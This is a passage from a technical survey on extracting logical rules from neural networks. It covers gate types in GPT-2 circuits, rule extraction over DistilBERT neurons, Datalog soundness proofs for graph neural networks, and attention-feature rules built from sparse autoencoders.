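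Adler and colleagues calculated how many neurons the average term's code can have. They trained networks with 32 inputs on terms of four variables and raised the number of terms from 2 to 64. About half of the *j* hidden neurons had positive output weights, and about half of the weights from the ℓ inputs to those neurons were positive, which makes *j*ℓ/4 positive weights. Each neuron in a term's code uses four of them, one for each variable, so with *k* terms the average code can have about *j*ℓ/(16*k*) neurons. For 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 terms, the formula gives 2, and codes in the trained networks averaged almost exactly 2 neurons. The networks also began to make errors at roughly this point. With only 4 terms and 64 neurons, the average code had 14 neurons, compared with about two if the signs had been random.

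The same limit appeared when networks were trained on several formulas at once, each with eight four-variable terms, using 32 shared neurons. A network with two formulas computed both correctly on 97 percent of test inputs, and a network with three computed all of them correctly on 95 percent. With four formulas, the number of terms equaled the number of neurons, and the error rate rose to about a third.

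Another task shows how much the codes leave out. Adler and colleagues trained networks with 128 inputs to detect four 1s in a row, then tried to do the same using only the codes and the activity of the neurons with positive output weights. This procedure missed 7.7 percent of positive cases and wrongly flagged 6.8 percent of negative ones, compared with 1.7 and 0.7 percent for the networks themselves. The codes still located every run correctly in 83 percent of inputs, although the networks had learned only to detect whether a run was present.

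All these networks have one hidden layer and take clean yes-or-no variables as input. Language models don't come with such a list of variables, and knowing which connectives a model uses doesn't identify the variables they connect. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a design whose MLP blocks consist of explicit "and" and "and not" units. Most of the quantities these units combine are still mixtures of unrelated features, and only a small subset can be read directly.

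### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

We can also look for logic in a network without knowing what its neurons represent. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) study how a component's effect depends on the connections that feed it. Suppose components A₁ and A₂ both feed component B. There are three types of gate:

- In an AND gate, B affects the model's output only if both connections are intact.
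- In an OR gate, B has its full effect as long as at least one connection is intact.
- In an ADDER gate, each connection contributes separately, so B's effect shrinks with every connection that is missing.

Each variable here represents whether a connection is intact, so a diagram of these gates predicts the effect of cutting connections, but it can't predict the model's answer to a new prompt.

To find the gates, researchers run the model on two nearly identical prompts. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Alice", which changes the answer. Noising starts from the clean run and replaces the value on one connection with its value from the corrupted run. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores the clean value on one connection.

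Chen and colleagues built a toy transformer with two attention heads to show why the direction matters. In their simulation, corrupting a connection means setting its value to zero. B then takes these values:

| Gate | Both clean | Only A₁ corrupted | Only A₂ corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Noising starts with both connections clean. In the AND gate, corrupting either one changes B from 1 to 0, so noising identifies both as important. In the OR gate, corrupting either one leaves B unchanged, so noising misses both. Denoising starts with both connections corrupted. Restoring either one leaves B at 0 in the AND gate but raises it to 1 in the OR gate, so denoising identifies both connections in the OR gate and neither in the AND gate. The ADDER gate's output changes under both methods.

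Search methods that remove connections one at a time recover part of an OR gate under noising. Once they have discarded A₁, removing A₂ takes B to 0, so they keep A₂. If they start with A₂, they keep A₁ instead, which is one reason repeated searches of the same model return different circuits.

Chen and colleagues run both a noising and a denoising search. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. If the noising search returned many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections would appear only in its results and be mislabeled AND, so the researchers keep the two resulting circuits the same size.

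They applied this to GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on three tasks. The first is the task with Mary and John. In the second, the model has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and in the third it has to follow "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". They used three existing search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections.

The gate labels were checked on the Mary and John task by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little damage, and for ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more than removing one. Circuits from the combined search reproduced the model's output about as well as equally large circuits from noising alone, but cutting them out of the model hurt its performance more. Circuits from the combined search also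 varied less between runs. The difference was largest for circuits of 5,000 connections, where two circuits from noising alone differed on average in about 690 more connections than two from the combined search.

The proportion of each gate found in GPT-2 depends heavily on the search method. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose effect exceeds a threshold, found similar numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. EAP, which estimates effects from gradients, found far fewer OR connections. EdgePruning, which optimises the whole selection at once, found mostly ADDER connections and few AND or OR connections. Across tasks and methods, however, ADDER gates contributed most to the output.

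On the Mary and John task, AND gates mostly joined components with different roles, while OR gates mostly joined components with the same role, which looks like redundancy. But some of GPT-2's redundancy doesn't fit an OR gate, because backup heads copy the correct name to the output only if the few heads that normally do so are disabled.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much noising the main heads or their backups lowers the score of the right name relative to the wrong one. The effect was 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the main heads, because the backups compensate when the main heads fail. The paper then averaged over many sets of components and held some later components at their clean values to prevent compensation. This raised the effect to 1.16 for the main heads and lowered it to 0.60 for the backups.

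A formula for this arrangement needs a "not", because the backup heads are active only when the main heads are inactive. None of the three gates can express "not", because restoring a connection never lowers B's value. For the same reason, no combination of these gates can compute parity.

### Turning a sum into true or false

An ADDER gate isn't a Boolean connective, because its output can take more than two values. With *n* inputs, it can take *n* + 1 values if they all contribute the same amount, and up to 2ⁿ if they contribute different amounts. Such gates are likely in a transformer, because every component adds its output to the residual stream.

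*CLUE*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), shows what is lost when researchers force these gates into propositional logic. The method helps a language model unlearn harmful information while keeping other skills. It finds one circuit for the information and another for the skills, translates both into CNF, and uses a solver to search for an assignment that breaks the first circuit and preserves the second. Suppose the harmful circuit computes "A or B" and the useful one computes "B and C". Breaking the harmful circuit requires removing both A and B, but the useful circuit depends on B. CLUE therefore marks B as a conflict and trains it on both goals.

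The solver accepts only true and false, so CLUE turns each ADDER gate into an OR gate in the harmful circuit and an AND gate in the useful one. Chen and colleagues argue that this is right for unlearning, since full removal means removing every contribution and full preservation means keeping every one. But it misdescribes the network. If an ADDER gate has two equal inputs and loses one, its value drops from 2 to 1, whereas an OR gate stays true and an AND gate becomes false.

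Replacing an ADDER gate with an OR or AND gate can change what a network computes. An ADDER gate with 21 equally weighted inputs, followed by a test for a sum of at least 11, computes whether a majority of 21 letters are *a*'s. With an OR gate in its place, the network would test for at least one *a*, and with an AND gate it would test whether all the letters are *a*'s. Propositional logic can represent the sum exactly with five extra variables as binary digits, but this turns the single gate into an adding circuit. Real-valued logics can express the sum directly.

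### Rules over hidden neurons

In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) use formulas to classify whole texts. They study a version of DistilBERT, a transformer with six layers and about 66 million parameters, that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Their method, NeuroLogic, turns a neuron into a yes-or-no variable by giving it a threshold. To find a good threshold for sadness, it adds the share of sad tweets on which the neuron reaches the threshold to the share of other tweets on which it stays below. The sum is 2 for a neuron that separates the groups perfectly and about 1 for a useless one. The 15 best neurons for each emotion become that emotion's "hidden predicates".

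Each sad tweet then gives a row of 15 bits. NeuroLogic writes every distinct row as an "and" term, joins the terms with "or", and uses a decision-tree learner to shorten the result. For the last layer, this leaves 114 terms across the four emotions, averaging four to six predicates each.

Geng and colleagues write the rules in first-order notation: for every *x*, if *p*₁(*x*) and *p*₂(*x*), or some other combination holds, then *x* is sad. But *x* stands for a whole tweet, and every predicate in the rule applies to that same tweet. Unlike the rule about grandparents, these rules don't relate two objects, and none of their variables range over words. Each rule is therefore a propositional formula over 15 bits, and "for every *x*" only means that the same formula applies to all tweets.

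The last-layer rules classify 80.58 percent of test tweets correctly, and DistilBERT classifies 80.59 percent correctly. These figures don't measure how often the rules and DistilBERT give the same answer, because two classifiers that are each wrong on about 19.4 percent of tweets could disagree on anywhere from almost none of the tweets to nearly 39 percent. Geng and colleagues do report agreement of 90 to 93 percent for small, fully connected networks on four simpler benchmarks.

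The result also depends on which layer's neurons the rules use. Rules over first-layer neurons are only 39 percent accurate. By the last layer, the network has done most of its computation, so rules over that layer describe the final decision but not how the network computes the predicates.

To relate the predicates to words, the researchers masked one word at a time and recorded which predicates changed. In the last layer, the main rule for sadness depended mostly on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". Using the resulting words to detect sadness directly gave an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for an existing list of emotion words. This readable version of the rule still makes many mistakes.

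### How long the formulas get

Propositional logic can express majority and parity at any fixed length, but without intermediate steps the formulas are as unwieldy as the Horn rules were. In a DNF formula for majority over 21 letters, every term must require at least 11 *a*'s, because a term that required fewer would also accept some string with only ten. The term that accepts a string with exactly 11 *a*'s must therefore require *a*'s at exactly those 11 positions, so each of the 352,716 possible choices of 11 positions needs its own term.

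Parity requires even more terms. Each term must specify every letter, because changing an unspecified letter would reverse the correct answer without changing the term's value. Each term therefore accepts only one string. Since 2ⁿ⁻¹ strings of length *n* have an even number of *a*'s, the formula needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, or 1,048,576 for strings of 21 letters.

Intermediate steps make both descriptions far smaller:

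| For 21 letters | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Terms in DNF | 352,716 | 1,048,576 |
| Nodes in a decision diagram | 121 | 41 |
| Neurons with 0-or-1 output | 1 | 22 |

A decision diagram for majority only needs to track the number of *a*'s and *b*'s read so far. It can stop when either count reaches 11, so it needs 11 × 11 nodes. A diagram for parity tracks whether the count so far is even or odd, as the Horn rules with helpers did, which takes one node for the first letter and two for each later letter. Each node translates into a few logic gates, so a Boolean circuit needs fewer than 400 gates for majority and fewer than 200 for parity.

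A single neuron computes majority if all its weights are 1 and its threshold is 11. Parity takes 21 hidden neurons that test for at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 21 *a*'s, plus an output neuron that alternately adds and subtracts their results. Looking for terms in the weights of these networks would not work, because every letter has the same weight to a given neuron and no group of variables stands out. Feature channel codes can reveal a formula only if the network computes a function with a reasonably short DNF.

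Small circuits for parity and majority also need more layers as the string gets longer. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites the result that parity is outside AC⁰, which means that with a fixed number of layers, the number of gates parity needs grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the string. The same is true of majority, because circuits with majority gates can compute parity with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates.

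None of the descriptions in the table applies to a string of 22 letters. NeuroLogic's formulas cover tweets of different lengths only because the network computes the predicates in them. Theorists who work with a family of circuits often require a single procedure that generates every circuit in the family. For parity, this procedure adds two nodes to the diagram for every extra letter, but it is a small program, and no propositional formula can state it.

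## Datalog rules tested against graph neural networks

Unlike propositional formulas, rules with variables can cover inputs of any size. Researchers have tested such rules most strictly on graph neural networks, which take a collection of facts of any size as input. These networks are not transformers, but their arithmetic is simple enough that researchers can often prove whether a rule is sound on all of the infinitely many possible inputs. The rules extracted from BERT had passed only tests on samples.

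In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024), Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues applied such proofs to R-GCN, a widely used design. They found no sound rules, even in networks that had learned almost perfectly from data generated by simple rules.

### Knowledge graphs and the networks that complete them

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts about entities. Some facts label one entity, as in "professor(Ada)", and others link two, as in "advises(Ada, Ben)". Most knowledge graphs are incomplete, so researchers train neural networks to predict the missing facts.

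A graph neural network gives every entity a vector. At the start, each position in the vector is 1 if the entity has a particular label and 0 if it doesn't. Each layer then computes a new vector for every entity:

new vector = ReLU(b + A × own vector + Σ_c B_c × sum of the *c*-neighbours' vectors)

Here *c* ranges over the types of link, and training sets the matrices A and B_c and the vector b. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula adds up the neighbours' vectors, so it works for any number of neighbours. Each position in the vector at a given layer is called a channel. After the last layer, each channel holds the score for one label, and the network predicts that label if the score reaches a threshold.

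This network can predict only labels. To predict links, Morris and colleagues also gave vectors to pairs of entities, so that "advises" becomes a label on the pair (Ada, Ben). The method can predict a new link only between entities that already appear together in some input fact.

A Datalog rule for such a network might be "advises(x, y) → professor(x)". In the version of Datalog used in these studies, a rule can also specify that two variables stand for different entities, so it can require at least two advisees. To be sound here, a rule must hold on every finite collection of facts.

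### Channels that can only rise

Datalog without negation is monotone, like Horn derivations, meaning that adding facts never removes a conclusion. Graph neural networks generally lack this property, because a new neighbour can lower a score through a negative weight. Morris and colleagues therefore examined the weights of each output separately.

All input channels are safe. A channel in a later layer is safe if none of its incoming weights is negative and it receives no input from an unsafe channel in the layer below. Adding facts cannot lower a safe channel's value, because its existing inputs stay the same or grow and new neighbours contribute zero or more.

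Some channels with negative weights can also only rise. If a channel can only fall as facts are added, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a value that can only rise. This works for an entity's own vector but not for its neighbours' vectors, because each new neighbour would add another negative term. Morris and colleagues call a channel "increasing" if this kind of reasoning shows that it can't fall, and "stable" if added facts never change it.

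For increasing and stable outputs, a finite check determines whether a rule is sound. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) introduced this check for networks without negative weights. To check "advises(x, y) → professor(x)", one runs the network on two tiny graphs, one where an entity advises a different entity and one where an entity advises itself. If the network predicts "professor" for the adviser in both, the rule is sound on every graph.

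Two graphs are enough because any graph that meets the rule's condition contains a copy of one of them. Renaming the entities doesn't change the score, and adding facts can't lower it. A rule with more variables requires more small graphs, one for each way its variables can stand for the same or different entities.

### Outputs with no sound rule

For outputs that added facts can lower, a small example shows how a rule fails. Suppose a one-layer network predicts label U with the score

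2 × (number of R-neighbours) − 0.5 × (number of P-neighbours)

and a threshold of 1. The candidate rule is "if x has an R-neighbour, then U(x)". We can start with one R-neighbour and add P-neighbours:

| P-neighbours | Score | Network predicts U | Rule concludes U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1.5 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | no | yes |

The third P-neighbour makes the rule unsound. Adding conditions doesn't make it sound. A rule that requires ten different R-neighbours holds with 38 P-neighbours but fails with 39. The original rule is complete, however, because the score can't reach 1 without at least one R-neighbour.

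Morris and colleagues proved a general version of this for networks with any number of layers. In a two-layer network, the proof begins with any rule for the output in question and a graph that contains only the facts the rule requires. It then adds one intermediate neighbour to the entity in the rule's conclusion, and attaches *d* identical new entities to that neighbour. Let y₀ be the starting vector of each new entity. Once *d* is large enough, the first layer gives the intermediate neighbour a vector of the form

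fixed part + *d* × y₁, where y₁ = ReLU(B_c y₀)

The second layer multiplies this by another matrix, B_c′, and adds the result to the original entity's scores. If the entry of B_c′y₁ for the output is negative, the output's score falls steadily as *d* grows and eventually drops below the threshold, so the network no longer derives the fact. The rule still does, because the construction only adds facts and the rule's conditions still hold. The rule is therefore unsound.

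An output is unbounded if some choice of starting vector and link types makes this entry negative. The argument applies to every rule with that output as its conclusion, so no such rule is sound, whatever its length. (The theorem excludes networks that predict every possible fact, because every rule is sound for them.) There are usually too many combinations of vectors and link types to try them all, so Morris and colleagues sampled 1,000 for each network. An output may therefore be unbounded even if none of the sampled combinations makes the entry negative.

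### Accurate networks without sound rules

The experiments used two-layer networks and ten random seeds per setting. Six of the datasets came from adding the consequences of known rules to two knowledge graphs, one about English words (WN) and one about general facts (FB). Some rules were as simple as "R(x, y) → S(x, y)" or "R(x, y) → R(y, x)". If a network learned such a rule in full, the rule would be sound for it.

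On these six datasets, R-GCN was between 92.2 and 99.7 percent accurate. Every output was unbounded in every run, so no rule was sound. Morris and colleagues designed one of the datasets to make the rules easy to learn, with most of the positive examples following from them. R-GCN reached 99.66 percent accuracy on that dataset but still had no sound rules.

The researchers also trained a version with every negative weight reset to zero after each training step. All its outputs are monotone, so the finite check applies. It did slightly worse than the ordinary network on one of the six datasets and better on the other five. Between 52 and 100 percent of the rules behind the data were sound for it. The networks could therefore represent these rules, but ordinary training had produced weights that violated them.

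Removing negative weights costs much more if the data contain exceptions. Another dataset mixed simple rules with rules of the form "R(x, y) and not S(y, z) → T(x, y)", where a link from *y* to any *z* cancels the conclusion. Morris and colleagues tried intermediate versions, in which they set the smallest weights to zero after each pass through the data until more than a chosen share of outputs was increasing or stable. The last column covers only the rules without "not":

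| Training | Accuracy | Unbounded outputs | Known rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Over 0% increasing or stable | 79.5% | 91% | 0% |
| Over 25% | 71.1% | 73% | 8% |
| Over 50% | 69.6% | 45% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 0% | 52% |

On three standard benchmarks, however, test accuracy was higher without negative weights, and on one it rose from 60 to 92 percent. Part of the gap may come from poorly chosen thresholds, because few validation examples were useful for setting them. The accuracy lost by requiring sound rules therefore depends heavily on whether the data contain exceptions.

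### Averages dilute the evidence

Many graph networks average the vectors of a node's neighbours instead of adding them, and R-GCN's original design allowed this. In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) show that averaging makes a network non-monotone even if no weight is negative. For example, if a network predicts U when at least half of an entity's neighbours have a certain label, one more neighbour without the label can cancel the prediction. They point out that first-order logic can't define this condition, so neither Datalog nor full first-order rules can describe such a network exactly.

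Sound rules can still exist, but they can say very little about neighbours. Suppose the rule "if x has a P-neighbour labelled A, then U(x)" is sound. It must hold when one P-neighbour in a hundred has the label, and when one in a million does. The average then approaches the value for neighbours with no labels at all. Since the score changes continuously with the average and must reach the threshold each time, it also reaches the threshold in the limit. The rule "if x has any P-neighbour, then U(x)" is therefore sound as well, and the neighbour's label was irrelevant. (The argument requires that a score exactly equal to the threshold counts as a yes.)

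Morris and Horrocks proved that any sound rule in a broad class of monotone rules follows from simpler sound rules, which mention only the entity's own labels and which types of neighbour it has. Each simpler rule can be checked by running the network once on a graph with two entities.

The restriction affected results on data generated by rules of the form "R(x, y) → R(y, x)". Averaging networks without negative weights were 100 percent accurate but had only 0.4 sound rules per run on average. For link prediction with the pair encoding, sound monotone rules essentially have to keep *x* and *y* in the same order, so they can't express symmetry. When the networks used sums instead of averages, all the generating rules were sound.

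### Sound but absurd rules

A sound rule describes the network accurately, including its mistakes. Morris and Horrocks trained averaging networks on data about a university and found that "everything is a publication" was a sound rule. Publications in that dataset have no incoming links, and a network without negative weights can't use the absence of links as evidence, so it could recognise publications only by giving that label to every entity. Another sound rule was that any department that is also an undergraduate student and advises someone is a full professor, though no sensible dataset would meet those conditions.

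Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, studied networks that can predict links between any two entities. A scoring function combines the entities' final vectors, for example by computing hᵀM_R t, where *h* and *t* are the vectors and M_R is a matrix for the link type. If all the weights are zero or positive, the system is monotone and a similar finite check works. Scoring functions based on distance aren't monotone, because increasing one entity's vector can move it away from the other. For some types of network and scoring function, they also proved that a finite Datalog program computes exactly the same function.

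On one general-knowledge benchmark, a monotone system raised accuracy from 59 to 91 percent, and 4,797 of the 162,000 possible one-condition rules were sound. One of the sound rules sampled was that a country's official language is its own county. On another benchmark, with a different scoring function, about 970 of 980 possible one-condition rules were sound. That system found every true link in the test set but was only 53 percent accurate, because it also accepted most of the false ones. A large number of sound rules can therefore be a sign that a network accepts too many false links.

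### What negation adds

A negation-free rule set can't be both sound and complete for a network if adding evidence can remove one of the network's conclusions. At best, the rules cover the conclusions that no further evidence can remove. If the network's output is unbounded, there are no such conclusions. The same problem arises wherever a network suppresses an answer, including inside attention.

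The obvious remedy is to allow conditions such as "not P(x)", which hold if the fact P(x) is absent. Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2024), in *Bridging Max Graph Neural Networks and Datalog with Negation*, proved that this is enough to describe networks that take the maximum over neighbours, even with negative weights. With maxima, each channel can take only finitely many values, because the inputs are 0 or 1 and each layer computes its values from finitely many combinations of earlier ones. The translation uses a helper label for every possible value of every channel and a rule for each combination. The rules follow the network layer by layer, so their intermediate conclusions correspond to its internal values.

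The complete program was too large to extract in practice, so the researchers extracted only the rules needed for single predictions. This took 8 to 37 seconds and produced 48 to 1,127 rules, depending on the benchmark. They acknowledge that programs of this size are hard to interpret.

The construction doesn't work for sums, because a sum can take infinitely many values. In the example with R- and P-neighbours, the rule "at least one R-neighbour and no three different P-neighbours → U" is sound. But an entity with two R-neighbours can have six P-neighbours, an entity with three can have ten, and so on. Each case needs a new rule, so no finite list of such rules is complete.

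For averaging networks, Morris and Horrocks extracted a sound rule for each individual prediction by describing the surrounding graph and limiting the number of neighbours, since extra neighbours could dilute the evidence. On the university data, these rules had 25 conditions on average, so each applied only to entities in very similar surroundings.

### Soundness on a narrower range of inputs

Soundness on all inputs is arguably too strict a requirement, since nobody will run a network on most of them. The proof guarantees only that some number of added neighbours breaks each rule. That number was three in the small example, but in a trained network it might be thousands, more than any entity in the real data has. Both 2024 papers call for work on weaker guarantees.

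In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) study a simplified graph network. For each prediction, they find a minimal set of features that is enough to preserve it. They then train decision trees on these sets and extract compact rules from the trees. They judge the rules by fidelity to the network, a form of behavioural agreement, and report a close match on benchmark data.

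A network can agree closely with a set of rules even when no rules are sound for it. On the dataset designed to be easy, R-GCN accepted 99.6 percent of the true test facts, most of which followed from the known rules, so the rules would have looked like an excellent description of the network on that test. This agreement may not last as the knowledge graph grows, because adding facts is what makes the rules fail.

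A better compromise is to state a range of inputs and prove soundness within it. In the example, "has an R-neighbour → U" is sound on every graph where no entity has more than two P-neighbours. A network with *L* layers can use only facts within *L* steps of an entity, so limiting the number of neighbours leaves finitely many cases to check, though often far too many in practice. Reporting how many added neighbours it takes to break each rule would also help, since users can rely more on a rule that takes three thousand to break than on one that takes three.

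### Majority and parity in Datalog

Restricting the inputs is also what allows Datalog to express parity. We can represent a string by facts stating which positions hold an *a* or a *b*, which position is next after which, and which are first and last. Seven rules then cover nonempty strings of every length:

- first(x) and a(x) → odd(x)
- first(x) and b(x) → even(x)
- even(x) and next(x, y) and a(y) → odd(y)
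- odd(x) and next(x, y) and a(y) → even(y)
- even(x) and next(x, y) and b(y) → even(y)
- odd(x) and next(x, y) and b(y) → odd(y)
- last(x) and even(x) → yes

The propositional version needed about 200 rules for length 50 alone. Both versions use the *b*'s in place of negation, which is safe only if every position has exactly one letter. If a position has a second letter, the rules can derive both "odd" and "even".

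Majority takes nine rules. They use position *k* to represent the number *k* and derive "at least *k* of the letters so far are *a*'s". For a string of length *n*, the answer is yes if this holds at the last position for some *k* ≥ *n* + 1 − *k*.

A two-layer graph network can't run either program on long strings, because information travels only two steps along the chain. If we link one central entity to every letter and discard the order, a single layer computes majority for strings of any length. Its score is the number of *a*'s minus the number of *b*'s, with a threshold of 1. Every added *b* lowers the score, so the output is unbounded and no negation-free rule for it is sound on all graphs. A sum network can't compute parity with this arrangement. On strings of only *a*'s, the score eventually only rises, only falls or stays constant as the string gets longer, so the answer can't keep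 alternating as parity requires.

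## Token-pattern rules for attention features in GPT-2 small

A Datalog rule that describes a language model, such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", needs predicates like "the token at this position is a Canadian city", but a transformer has no built-in list of predicates. Friedman and colleagues took their predicates from sparse autoencoders, then used the weights of GPT-2 small to work out which pairs of predicates make an attention head respond.

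### Sparse autoencoder features as predicates

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few standard pieces. It has a dictionary of feature vectors d₁, d₂, … and approximates each vector *x* as

x ≈ f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …

The activation of feature *j*, written fⱼ(x), is never negative, and training pushes most activations to zero. If we call a feature active wherever its activation is above zero, the feature becomes a yes-or-no predicate over positions. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per position, and its dictionary has 24,576 features, so meanings that share neurons can still get separate features.

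Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. This method is subjective and can't show what turns the feature off. Friedman and colleagues instead describe features by rules. They used an existing autoencoder for the vectors that enter each layer, and trained a new one, with 2,048 features, on the output of each of the model's 144 attention heads. The rules explain these output features in terms of the input features.

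### From weights to pairs of features

A head's output is a weighted average over positions, so the activation of an output feature at position *t* is

activation = ReLU(Σᵢ αₜᵢ vᵢ), where vᵢ = Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) · value(k)

The value score, value(k), measures how strongly input feature *k* pushes the output feature up or down once the head attends to it. The attention weights αₜᵢ come from applying the softmax to the scores

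sₜᵢ = Σ_q Σₖ f_q(xₜ) · fₖ(xᵢ) · attn(q, k)

Here attn(q, k) measures how much feature *q* at the current position attracts attention to feature *k* at another position. Both kinds of number depend only on the weights and the dictionaries, so one can compute them without running the model. The formulas omit the autoencoder's error and some constants. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same double sum with its bias terms, each of which depends on a feature at one of the two positions or on no feature.

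One output feature in the first layer responds to "then" after an earlier "If". The value score of "If" is 0.139, and the attention score of the pair is 0.132. Suppose "If" has activation 5 and "then" has activation 4, so the pair adds 4 × 5 × 0.132 = 2.64 to the score. If the head gives "If" half its attention, the output feature receives 0.5 × 5 × 0.139, or about 0.35.

### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

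Friedman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rule. We can write them as statements about the current position *t*, where Q might be "speaks", K "Canadian city" and D "Montreal":

- **Skip-gram:** Q(t), and K(i) for some i ≤ t → active
- **Absence:** Q(t), and K(i) for some i ≤ t, and D(j) for no j ≤ t → active
- **Counting:** Q(t), and K holds at more positions up to *t* than D does → active

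Skip-gram rules can be written in Datalog, but absence rules also need negation. Counting rules include majority, which is outside AC⁰, so first-order logic cannot express them in general, even with arithmetic on positions. Logics with counting can express them.

Softmax produces absence rules because attention weights must sum to 1, so a high score at one position lowers the weights at the others. Suppose one key has score 2 and eight other tokens have score 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.39, the key gets a weight of 7.39 / (7.39 + 8) = 0.48. Adding a distractor with score 3, where exp(3) is about 20.09, lowers the key's weight to 7.39 / (7.39 + 20.09 + 8) = 0.21. An extra token with score 0 would have lowered it only to 0.45.

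A distractor can switch a feature off even if its own value score is zero. Autoencoders usually add a learned constant before the ReLU. If the key's value score is 1, all other value scores are 0 and the constant is -0.3, the activation is 0.18 without the distractor and zero with it. Adding to the input can therefore remove a conclusion, as in the graph networks that average over neighbours.

All the weights at a position share the same denominator, so whether the feature is active depends only on the sign of a sum. If *c* is the constant that the autoencoder subtracts, the feature is active exactly when

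Σᵢ exp(sₜᵢ) · (vᵢ − c) > 0

Each token's value counts toward the feature, and tokens with higher scores count more. Take *c* = 0, and let cities such as Vancouver have value 1 and Montreal −1. If all their scores are equal, the feature follows a counting rule. If Montreal scores 3 and the others 2, each Montreal counts about 2.7 times as much, so it takes three Vancouvers to outweigh one Montreal. If Montreal scores 7 instead, it takes 149 Vancouvers, which in a short text amounts to an absence rule. There is therefore no sharp boundary between the rule types.

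The same inequality can express majority. If all tokens have equal scores, and *a* has value 1 and *b* has value −1, the feature is active exactly when a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s, whatever its length. Skip-gram rules over letters can't express this. The strings *aab* and *abb* contain the same letters and end in the same one, so every such rule gives the same result for both, but only *aab* has a majority of *a*'s. The inequality can't express parity if the head has no information about position. On strings of only *a*'s, every token contributes with the same sign, so the feature is active at every length or at none.

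A head can also count a single word if some fixed token, such as the first in the text, receives the rest of the attention. If that token has an exponentiated score of 4 and each occurrence of the word has 1, the word's total weight is 0.20 after one occurrence, 0.33 after two and 0.43 after three. With *c* = 0.4, the feature activates at the third occurrence. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature in GPT-2 small that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. They show only a few counting rules and don't estimate how common such rules are.

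### How well skip-gram rules fit

With 24,576 input features, each head has about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features. For each output feature, the researchers kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways. The weight-based ranking multiplies each pair's value and attention scores. The gradient-based ranking puts an adjustable multiplier on each pair's attention score and measures, on a small training set, how strongly the output feature's activation responds to changes in that multiplier.

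The description joins the top pairs with "or" and predicts that the output feature is active if any pair matches and both of that pair's scores are positive. For the "If … then" feature, one pair explains most of the behaviour. Another feature, which fires in various passages about cars, requires a longer list, with pairs such as "vehicle … cruise" and "truck … seat".

The researchers sampled 100 features per head and tested each feature's rules on prefixes, which are texts cut off at some token. Half were the prefixes on which the feature had its highest activations, and half were random prefixes on which its activation was zero. The main text gives 100 of each kind, but the appendix gives 150. They report precision, the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall, the share of real activations that the rules predict.

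About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, although the paper sets no cut-off for "well". The gradient-based ranking reached higher recall with fewer pairs, but with lower precision. The rules fit features in later layers less well, and those features needed more pairs.

The test is easier than ordinary text. Random negative prefixes rarely resemble the positive ones, so they seldom expose a rule that fires too often. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recall over precision. The equal split between positive and negative prefixes also raises precision. Suppose a description fires on 95 percent of active positions and 5 percent of inactive ones. Its precision is 95 percent on a balanced test, but only 16 percent if the feature is active at one position in a hundred. A description that never predicts an activation gets a precision of 1 by definition,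 which inflates the precision of very short lists.

The descriptions in this test also contain no absence rules, because the pipeline starts from the keys with the highest value scores and so discards distractors at the first step. The researchers looked for distractors separately.

### How common absence rules are

For each output feature, they took its strongest pair, *k* and *q*, and searched for a distractor *k′* that attracts more attention from *q* than *k* does and has a negative value score. The paper gives several figures for the results, and they count different things:

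| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over a fourth | Features in the first layer that have a distractor (abstract) |
| Over a third | Skip-gram features that have one; the introduction doesn't clearly say in which layers |
| A majority | Skip-gram features that have one (results section) |
| Rising in higher layers | Output features that have one, layer by layer (appendix) |
| 5 to 25 percent | Passages matching "*k* … *q*" that also contain the distractor |

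The share can be a quarter in the first layer and a majority overall because it grows with depth. The last figure is a better guide to practice, since a distractor has no effect unless it appears alongside the pair. The search also accepts any negative value score, however close to zero, and it covers 24,576 candidates, so some of the distractors it finds may hardly matter.

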